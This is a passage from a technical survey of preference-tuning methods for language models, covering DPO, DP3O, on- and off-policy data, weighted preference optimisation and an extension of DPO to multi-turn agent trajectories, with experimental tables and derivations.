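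Tests on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, matched the theory. RLHF did better than DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers, while DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model and left the policy unrestricted. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, the separate reward model's advantage in predicting preferences grew as the number of pairs fell.

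### DP3O: a reward model without fresh samples

If a separate reward model learns more than DPO does from the same pairs, DPO might benefit from the reward model's output even without new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) test this idea in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They compare offline DPO with iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new responses in rounds and a reward model trained on the original pairs labels them.

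The main experiments used single-turn conversations from Anthropic's dialogue dataset and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" preferences. A separate reward model, with the same backbone as the policy, estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward and was better at picking out the best and worst of up to 16 generated responses.

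Their method, DP3O, first trains the separate reward model on the original pairs. For each pair, the reward model gives a probability $\hat p$ that the response labelled as preferred really is better. DP3O mixes this probability with the original label to form a target $t$, and trains the policy to match it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,t \log \sigma(m) + (1-t)\log \sigma(-m)\,\big], \qquad t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

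Here $m$ is the margin. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and α = 0 uses only the reward model's probabilities. With α = 0.5 and $\hat p$ = 0.7, the target is 0.85. The update then raises the margin until it reaches 1.73 and lowers it if it exceeds that value, whereas DPO always raises it.

Probabilities can be more useful than labels because human preferences vary. If people prefer one response 70% of the time, a single label has a 30% chance of favouring the other, but a target of 0.7 does not depend on who labelled the pair. The benefit depends on the accuracy of the reward model's estimate, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate estimate can introduce more error than it removes.

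The experiments allow a rough comparison of the two possible causes. The numbers are average win rates against the starting model and the dataset's preferred responses.

| Preference signal | Original responses only | Three rounds of new responses |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | 63.3% (DPO) | 66.8% (labels from the implicit reward) |
| Separate reward model | 68.0% (DP3O) | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |

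New responses raised the win rate by 3.5 percentage points without the separate reward model and by 4.7 with it. The separate reward model added 4.7 points without new responses and 5.9 with them. Both therefore seem to help by similar amounts. The comparison is imperfect because DP3O uses probabilities, while the two methods in the right-hand column use definite labels. Combining probabilities with new responses gave a win rate of 74.3%. DP3O did worse when it took its probabilities from DPO's implicit reward instead of the separate model.

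DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, 42% less than the 2.67 hours for iterative DPO, while ordinary DPO took 0.92 hours. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O's performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, but in this experiment it closed only about half of the gap between ordinary and iterative DPO. On larger models the gains over DPO were modest. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B, while MT-Bench scores were the same.

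The value of new responses depended heavily on label quality. Zhang and colleagues randomly flipped some of the preferences in the training data and repeated the comparison.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO got worse every round. The inaccurate reward model labelled the new responses badly, and the policy then trained on those mistakes. Fresh samples can therefore hurt performance when the reward model is poor.

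### How far the explanations agree

DP3O improves on DPO without any new responses, which suggests that the reward model is important. But in the shuffled replay experiment, a separate preference model supplied every label, and the policy still did little better than one trained offline. The two results are compatible if a better labeller helps even on old responses but cannot fully replace samples that arrive when the current policy is likely to write them.

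The main comparisons each change more than one thing.

| Comparison | Intended difference | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Online training and shuffled replay | Order of the data | Whether weak responses come early or late |
| Offline and online DPO on summaries | Fresh samples and reward model labels | Contrast between responses, since the online pairs are the best and worst of 25 |
| DPO and DP3O | Separate reward model | Definite labels or probabilities |
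| Iterative DPO with each kind of labeller | Source of the labels | The new responses in later rounds, because the policies diverge |

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under exact optimisation, on-policy samples cannot help when their labels come from a model trained on the old pairs, and they object that nobody has identified how such samples could help in practice. But the policies in the DeepMind experiments could not rank their own responses, so real training can stop far from the optimum, and the choice of samples can affect where it stops. The squeezing effect is one possible mechanism, because pushing down a likely response moves less probability to the model's usual answer than pushing down an unlikely one.

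The summarisation experiments may also not meet the theorem's condition of equivalent reward models and policies. Zhang and colleagues point out that in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the output layer for a reward has about 2,000 parameters, while the layer for token probabilities has about 103 million. When they assigned preference labels at random, DPO fitted the labels almost perfectly in three passes over the data, but the separate reward model stayed near chance. Although the test measures only what each model learned in those passes and not everything it could represent, it suggests that the reward model is less prone to fitting noise. That would give it an advantage whether or not judging is inherently easier than generating.

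The researchers even disagree about why online DPO roughly matched offline DPO in the experiment where the starting policy had generated the responses in the original pairs. Swamy and colleagues find the match unsurprising because the online version merely relabelled samples from the same policy. Shi and colleagues cite it as evidence that fresh samples do little for a policy too weak to represent the optimum. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a larger policy trained on the same pairs. The match should persist if it came from the source of the responses, but online DPO could begin to pull ahead if the cause was the policy's weakness.

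## When off-policy pairs work, and how to refresh or reweight them

Most of the experiments so far favour training a model on its own responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues put the general lesson in the title of a 2024 paper, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. But later work found that a weak model can learn much more from other models' responses than from its own, and that a model can even improve by training on pairs in which both responses are worse than its own.

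### Which data help depends on the model

Sun, Li and colleagues trained three models for two rounds, with every order of on-policy and off-policy pairs, in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (2025). The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, and the model being trained generated the on-policy ones. A separate ranking model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs, so both kinds of data were judged by the same standard. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

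| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

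In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from its own responses and 3.1 from UltraFeedback. Zephyr, here a model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, gained 5.6 points from its own responses and 12.7 from UltraFeedback. Zephyr also did better when the off-policy round came first, reaching 33.3% compared with 22.2% when it came second. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, did better with off-policy pairs in every comparison, but the differences were under two points on a benchmark of 805 prompts.

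In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a similar split, with off-policy data working slightly better for a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and on-policy data working better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They attributed this to the quality of the starting model, since Mistral's own responses included few good examples to learn from.

Sun and colleagues turn this into an account with two stages. During "preference injection", the model rarely writes anything the judge rates highly, so sampling from it turns up few good responses and a varied outside dataset teaches it more. During "preference fine-tuning", the model already writes good responses, and it gains more from comparisons among them. Their test for which stage a model has reached takes three steps:

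1. For each prompt, take two responses from the model and two from the off-policy dataset.
2. Let the judge compare each of the model's responses with each of the dataset's, which makes four comparisons.
3. Count the wins over all prompts. If the model's responses win more than half, train on them, and otherwise train on the dataset.

In theory, the test measures whether the model or the dataset's source is closer to an ideal distribution of text that agrees with the judge on every comparison. This would normally require the probability each source assigns to the other's responses. Sun and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that each source always assigns higher probability to its own responses, which reduces the measure to a simple win rate.

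The test identified the better data in eight of the nine cases in the table. Llama-3's responses won 62% to 69% of comparisons and Phi-2's won 23% to 25%. Zephyr's won 40% before training and 66% after an off-policy round. A caption in the paper defines the score as the dataset's share of wins, which would reverse the rule, but the algorithm and the results only make sense with the model's share. The test was also right in all six cases with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, although Pythia's first round of training lowered its win rate with either kind of data.

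The case the test got wrong was Zephyr after an on-policy round. Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons, so the test recommended on-policy pairs, but these added 5.5 points and off-policy pairs added 8.5. Length probably inflated the 58%, since the responses won only 46% in a length-adjusted comparison. The test failed more badly when Sun and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with that of SLiC-HF, a related method. It recommended on-policy pairs for Llama-3 after an off-policy round, and training on them cut the model's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

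A win rate also doesn't measure variety, which an experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests is important. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write a third dataset for Zephyr, with better but less varied responses than UltraFeedback's. Training on this dataset before any other preference data raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as training on Zephyr's own responses and far less than training on UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, the new dataset added 8.6 points, against 3.0 for more UltraFeedback pairs and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that variety matters most early on and quality later, though the later result may also arise because a model already trained on UltraFeedback has less left to learn from it. A judge would almost certainly have preferred Llama-3's responses to those Zephyr gave before preference training, so anyone relying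 on the win-rate test would have chosen a dataset that was no better than on-policy data at that stage.

### How good the preferred response has to be

If a weak model needs outside responses, it helps to know which response in each pair has to be good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tests this by using a reward model to sort five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into quality tiers. One set of runs always uses the worst response as the dispreferred one and varies the preferred response. Another always uses the best response as the preferred one and varies the dispreferred response. The starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, had a length-adjusted win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

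| Tier of the response that varies | Preferred response varies | Dispreferred response varies |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 36.5% | |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Worst | | 36.5% |

Better preferred responses raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while varying the dispreferred responses changed it by at most 2.9. A better preferred response also widens the gap within the pair, so further runs tested the two effects separately. With the preferred responses unchanged, widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 reward points added only 1.4 points to the win rate. Improving the preferred responses by two to three reward points while keeping the gap similar added seven to nine. The paper concludes that DPO can't be expected to make a model much better than the preferred responses it trains on.

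Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that off-policy pairs can work. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and had one small model write every preferred response and a smaller one from the same family write every dispreferred response. They assigned the labels by model size alone, without judging the responses. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and other skills.

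| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs, from much larger models with GPT-4o as judge | | 63.0 |

Tülu improved even when the better of its two teacher models scored 11 points below it, and preference data from the best pair of weak models worked as well as data whose GPT-4o labels alone had cost about $10,000. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback pairs from weaker models, DPO raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered it to 56.1.

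A formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* explains how this can happen, despite the paper's pessimistic conclusion. Suppose one source $\pi_w$ writes every preferred response and another source $\pi_l$ independently writes every dispreferred one. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

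In one example, a problem has one right and one wrong answer, and the preferred source is right 30% of the time, the dispreferred source 20%, and the model 50%. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the right answer's probability by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and the wrong answer's by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and rescaling gives 63% for the right answer. At β = 0.1, the optimum is 99.5%. The model improves even though both sources are less accurate than it is, because the loss depends on the ratio of their probabilities for each answer. Real training stops well short of this optimum but still moves the model towards it.

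Geng and colleagues demonstrated the effect by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs with three headings in the preferred response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81, with nearly every word its own heading.

They also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred responses mattered until it matched that of the model being trained, and very little after that. This seems to contradict the tier experiment, but much of the gain there came on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares chat responses. Between the low and best tiers, scores rose by 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and by 1.1 on GSM8K, which consists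 of school mathematics problems.

Training on strong responses can even make a model worse. Tülu got worse after training on pairs in which a response from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model was preferred to one from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both responses became less probable during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid responses better than any it wrote itself.

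### Outside pairs in a large training run

The report *Olmo 3* (2025), on an openly released family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the idea at scale. To train its reasoning models, the developers paired responses from Qwen3-32B with responses from Qwen3-0.6B for 200,000 prompts. More fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's responses alone had made the model worse, but the same responses were useful when paired with much worse ones. They chose a fixed pair of models partly because there were too few open reasoning models for the usual method of collecting responses from many models and having a judge rank them.

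The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's averages over ten benchmarks, from a single run. The reinforcement learning mostly used rewards that a program can check.

| Training | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO improved the model more than 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning did, and combining the two worked best. After DPO, the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 57.6 to 62.7, but the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 77.9 to 75.9. Off-policy pairs can therefore either replace on-policy training or prepare a model for it, which agrees with Zephyr's best result.

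A developer may not need to train on all the pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a study of reasoning data, reports that the 5,000 pairs with the largest quality gaps worked about as well as the full set of 16,500, and sometimes better.

### When style gives the label away

The formula for the optimum amplifies every difference between the two sources, so a longer response or a favourite layout counts as much as a right answer. Geng and colleagues prove, for a simple classifier, that learning from the gap between two weak teachers usually improves a stronger student, but the proof relies on the teachers' errors being mostly unrelated to the student's. A consistent difference in style is a different kind of noise, because it has the same direction in every pair.

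Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a single feature reveals. Let $p_w$ be the share of the preferred model's responses that have the feature, and $p_l$ the share for the other model. Someone who sees only this feature can pick out the preferred response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_w - p_l|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone are enough to pick the preferred response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the difference stays the same. When many models write the responses and a judge assigns the labels, a given style appears in both preferred and rejected responses, so it predicts the label less well, unless good responses in general tend to share that style.

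The researchers took a dataset of responses from many models, ranked by a judge, and replaced the responses with ones from fixed pairs of models. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, for which the original dataset was designed, and six other models. OLMo2's average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points with the original data and fell by an average of 0.1 points across several fixed pairs. Three of the six other models did not improve when trained on responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Yet the fixed-pair data looked better during training, because the implicit rewards ranked more of its response pairs correctly.

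Length was one clue to which model wrote a response. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the preferred response was longer in 55% of the judged pairs. However, the loss was adjusted for length, and pairs of OLMo2 models did badly even though their responses hardly differed in length. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting separated the two responses fairly well for one pair of models and perfectly for another.

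Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models and used the models' benchmark scores, instead of a judge, to decide which response was preferred. Average gains rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2-1.5B, but did not rise for Mistral-7B. The judged data still produced much larger gains.

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of judged data using a single pair of models, on both Tülu and OLMo-2-7B. The two groups used different starting models, prompts and pairs, and neither set of experiments explains the disagreement. Curci and colleagues did not retrain with the style differences removed, so style remains a plausible cause that nobody has isolated. A simple precaution before training on pairs from two fixed models is to check whether formatting and length alone predict the labels.

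### Refreshing the pairs

A model that already writes good responses has more to gain from fresh ones. Online DPO collects them before every update, and Guo, Zhang and colleagues proposed a version with labels from an AI model in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024). In the version that Lanchantin and colleagues tested, an update has four steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
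2. A reward model scores them, or for mathematics a program checks the final answers.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair. For mathematics, the pair is a random correct response and a random incorrect one.
4. The policy takes one step on the ordinary DPO loss, and the updated policy writes the next batch.

Iterative DPO refreshes the pairs only once per round. This is simpler to run because generation and training don't have to alternate quickly, but the pairs are stale by the end of each round.

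To find out how much staleness matters, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in separate runs for mathematics and chat. Every $s$ updates, they replaced the model generating the responses with a fresh copy of the policy. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
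|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | not run | not run | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

For mathematics, pairs up to 99 updates old worked as well as fresh ones, within the margin of error. Offline DPO also started with on-policy pairs but never refreshed them, and it achieved only about half the gain on Math500. Occasional refreshing was therefore enough, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm.

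Infrequent refreshing worked less well for chat. The 1,000 training prompts filled only 32 updates, so refreshing every 100 updates ($s = 100$) meant about three passes over the same responses, and training became unstable. Refreshing every ten updates recovered nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, it scored seven points below fully online training when GPT-4o was the judge, but less than one point below when the judge was an older GPT-4 model.

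Refreshing takes computation and makes training somewhat less stable. The experiments used 32 processors for training and at least 8 more to generate responses. A larger $s$ uses these processors more efficiently because the copy of the model that generates responses can work through many prompts in parallel while training continues. DPO needs less memory than GRPO because it trains on only two responses per prompt, while GRPO trains on the whole group of responses.

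Training sometimes diverged suddenly, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to adjust the optimiser to prevent this. On mathematics, if the reference policy stayed frozen, responses could become so short that accuracy fell. Updating the reference along with the generating copy reduced that risk, but the implicit KL penalty then measures distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original.

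### Reweighting the pairs

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), from Zhou and colleagues, keeps the old pairs but gives more weight to those the current policy is more likely to generate. The idea comes from a thought experiment in which the policy samples pairs of responses forever, and a pair is kept only if it already appears in the labelled dataset. Each pair would then appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, so multiplying its loss by this product has the same effect without sampling.

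For real responses the product would be vanishingly small and would vary enormously with length. WPO therefore uses an average per token, and divides by the probability that the policy would typically give to a token it sampled itself:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The loss becomes

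$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Training treats the weights as constants, so the model can't lower its loss by changing them.

Suppose that at every position the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The denominator is $0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46$. A long response sampled from the policy contains the three tokens in those proportions, and its weight is about 0.89. A response from another model that always uses the least likely token has a weight of $0.1/0.46 = 0.22$. A pair of the policy's own responses has a weight of $0.89^2 = 0.78$, and a pair of the other model's responses has a weight of $0.22^2 = 0.05$, a ratio of about 17. Without the denominator, prompts on which the policy is confident would count for more than prompts on which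 it is less confident, even if all the responses were sampled from the policy.

On UltraFeedback, WPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral-7B, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without the denominator in WPO's weights, Mistral reached only 22.0%. The weights add almost no computation, since training computes the token probabilities anyway.

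But WPO can only reweight the pairs already in the dataset. In the earlier example where both responses had a probability of 1%, it would give the pair almost no weight, and the model would still learn nothing about its usual answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a gap to real on-policy data remains. WPO also didn't improve every skill. With a mixture of on-policy and off-policy data, Llama-3 scored 75.1 on GSM8K after DPO and 66.7 after WPO.

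### Mixing the two kinds of data

Mixing the data helped far more than weighting it. For each prompt, Zhou and colleagues sampled five responses from the starting model, added one from GPT-4 Turbo, and had GPT-4 Turbo score all six. Ordinary DPO on these pairs reached 37.9% with Mistral and 44.2% with Llama-3, up from 20.6% and 28.2% with UltraFeedback pairs. Some of that increase probably arises because AlpacaEval compares each model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. With WPO on every dataset, the mixture still beat purely on-policy and purely off-policy data for both models.

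A small share of on-policy data may be enough. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, using the model's own responses as the dispreferred ones in 10% of the pairs raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and using 20% did no better. With poorer preferred responses, the win rate rose only two points, from 25.8% to 27.7%, so on-policy dispreferred responses did not make up for weak preferred ones. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points in the mixture with the larger gain.

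Both studies put the model's own responses on the dispreferred side, and Zhou and colleagues found that using the model's own responses matters most there. Weighting pairs only by the probability of the dispreferred response worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting only by that of the preferred response was usually worse than plain DPO. The squeezing effect may explain this, since it tends to be stronger when the dispreferred response is unlikely.

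On-policy dispreferred responses have a limit of their own, which shows up when the preferred responses stay fixed and the current policy writes all the others, good or bad. At the start, every pair has the same weight, so the downward pushes add up to the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own samples. That average is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

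The only remaining effect is to make the preferred responses more likely, as in ordinary fine-tuning. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that for small β, training stays roughly equivalent to fine-tuning later on, with an added KL penalty. In its UltraFeedback experiment, this form of online DPO reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning on the same preferred responses. Training on such pairs goes beyond imitation only if a judge selects which of the model's responses to make less likely.

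### Bad judges and missing answers

Every method that labels new responses depends on the judge, and repeated rounds can magnify the judge's mistakes, as they did for iterative DPO in the DP3O experiments with flipped labels. HyPO avoids this problem because its fresh samples need no labels.

Even with an accurate judge, training can weaken skills the judge doesn't measure. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on chat prompts alone, with a reward model as judge, its AlpacaEval score rose from 32.0 to 62.8, but its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Its responses also grew longer, because the reward model tended to score longer responses higher. Training on both chat and mathematics prompts, with a program to check the mathematics, gave 65.6 on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on Math500.

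The other limit is the model's ability. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, eight samples contain a correct answer only 8% of the time. If it succeeds once in a thousand, the figure is 0.8%, and even 64 samples raise it only to 6%. Without a correct answer there is no pair, and the computation is wasted. In one of Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, about half of the mathematics prompts in each batch yielded no pair because the responses were all right or all wrong. On a chat prompt the judge can always rank the responses, but even the best one may be poor. A stronger model or a person can supply the good response that sampling misses, but that response is off-policy.

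## The DPO formula in tasks with an environment

The original derivation of DPO assumes that the policy writes every token of the responses being compared. In an agent's trajectory, however, some of the text comes from a search engine, a program or a user. Redoing the derivation shows that DPO remains sound for whole trajectories if the environment always gives the same reply to the same actions. If replies vary by chance, DPO attributes the effects of chance to the model's actions.

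### The derivation for trajectories

Let the state $s_t$ be everything in the model's context before action $a_t$: the prompt, the earlier actions and the environment's replies to them. A trajectory $\tau$ starts at the prompt $s_0$, contains $T$ actions and ends at $s_T$, which includes the last reply. It earns a reward $R(\tau)$ at the end. The objective is the same as before, but with a KL penalty at every state the agent visits:

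$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) - \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \Big]$$

The solution works backwards from the end. Let $V(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the highest average reward, minus the remaining penalties, that any policy can achieve from there. At the end only the reward is left, so $V(s_T) = R(\tau)$. Let $Q(s_t, a_t)$ be the average value of the next state once the agent has acted but before the environment replies:

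$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big]$$

Choosing an action is now the same problem as choosing a single response, with $Q$ in place of the reward. The optimal policy therefore has the same form, and $V(s)$ takes the place of $\beta \log Z(x)$:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

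Taking logarithms gives $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$.

The final reward equals the starting value plus all the changes in value along the way. Each change has two parts. The action moves the value from $V(s_t)$ to $Q(s_t,a_t)$, and the environment's reply moves it from there to $V(s_{t+1})$. Adding up both parts over the trajectory gives

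$$R(\tau) = V(s_0) + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big( V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big] \Big)}_{\text{luck}}$$

The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the environment's replies were than expected. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) derive essentially this formula for agents that use tools in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*.

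In a deterministic environment, the next state is known as soon as the agent acts, so luck is zero. Two trajectories from the same prompt also share $V(s_0)$, which cancels as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did for single responses. Only the log-ratios of the actions remain, and the margin becomes

$$\beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}$$

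This is ordinary DPO with a trajectory as the response, and the two trajectories can have different lengths. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) confirms the equivalence starting from the individual steps. It shows that multiplying the optimal policy's probabilities at each step gives the optimal distribution over whole responses.

### Does the normalising constant cancel?

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token of a response as an action. The next state is the text so far plus the new token, so the environment is deterministic. The values of the intermediate states therefore cancel when rewards are summed along a response, and the value of the shared starting state, $V(s_0)$, cancels when the two responses are compared. The paper suggests that DPO on full trajectories could also teach web-browsing agents how best to explore, but its derivation supports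 this only if the websites respond deterministically.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, claim that the normalising constant can't cancel when a task has several turns, because it depends on the current state. They start from this formula for the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)}$$

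Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward of an action, and the formula omits β. The formula is correct for a task with a single action. With several actions, solving it for the reward and summing over the steps leaves a separate $\log Z(s_t)$ for every state. Two trajectories that pass through different states have different $\log Z$ terms, which don't cancel when one trajectory's total reward is subtracted from the other's.

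The correct formula has $Q$ in the exponent, and $Q$ includes the value of the next state. Each intermediate value is then added once and subtracted once, leaving only $V(s_0)$, so the claim is wrong for deterministic environments. In a random environment, a term does remain in the comparison, but it comes from chance in the transitions rather than from the normalising constants. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, likewise extend DPO to multi-step tasks only when the transitions are deterministic.

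### When replies vary by chance

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between actions A and B. The reference policy chooses each half the time, and β is 0.1. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The values of $Q$ are 0.6 and 0.5, so the optimal policy chooses A $e^{0.1/0.1} \approx 2.7$ times as often as B, or 73% of the time. The table splits the reward of each possible trajectory into the three terms of the formula.

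| Trajectory | Reward | Starting value | β × log-ratio of the action | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 1 | 0.562 | 0.038 | 0.4 |
| A fails | 0 | 0.562 | 0.038 | −0.6 |
| B succeeds | 1 | 0.562 | −0.062 | 0.5 |
| B fails | 0 | 0.562 | −0.062 | −0.5 |

A developer now samples trajectories from the reference policy, pairs each success with a failure, and runs DPO. On average, 49 of every 99 pairs contain the same action twice. Their margin is always zero, so they have no effect on training. Of the other 50, A succeeds and B fails in 30, and the reverse happens in 20. The loss is lowest when the model predicts that A wins 60% of these comparisons, which requires a margin of $\log 1.5 = 0.41$. At β = 0.1, this makes A about 58 ($1.5^{10}$) times as likely as B, so the policy chooses A 98% of the time.

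Luck averages to zero over all trajectories, but sorting them by outcome puts the lucky ones on the preferred side. In the average pair, luck accounts for 0.99 of the one-point difference in reward and the choice of action for 0.01. DPO has no term for luck, so it attributes the whole difference to the actions.

For success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the margin at the optimum should be $p_A - p_B$. DPO instead aims for the difference in log-odds:

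$$\log \frac{p_A}{1-p_A} - \log \frac{p_B}{1-p_B}$$

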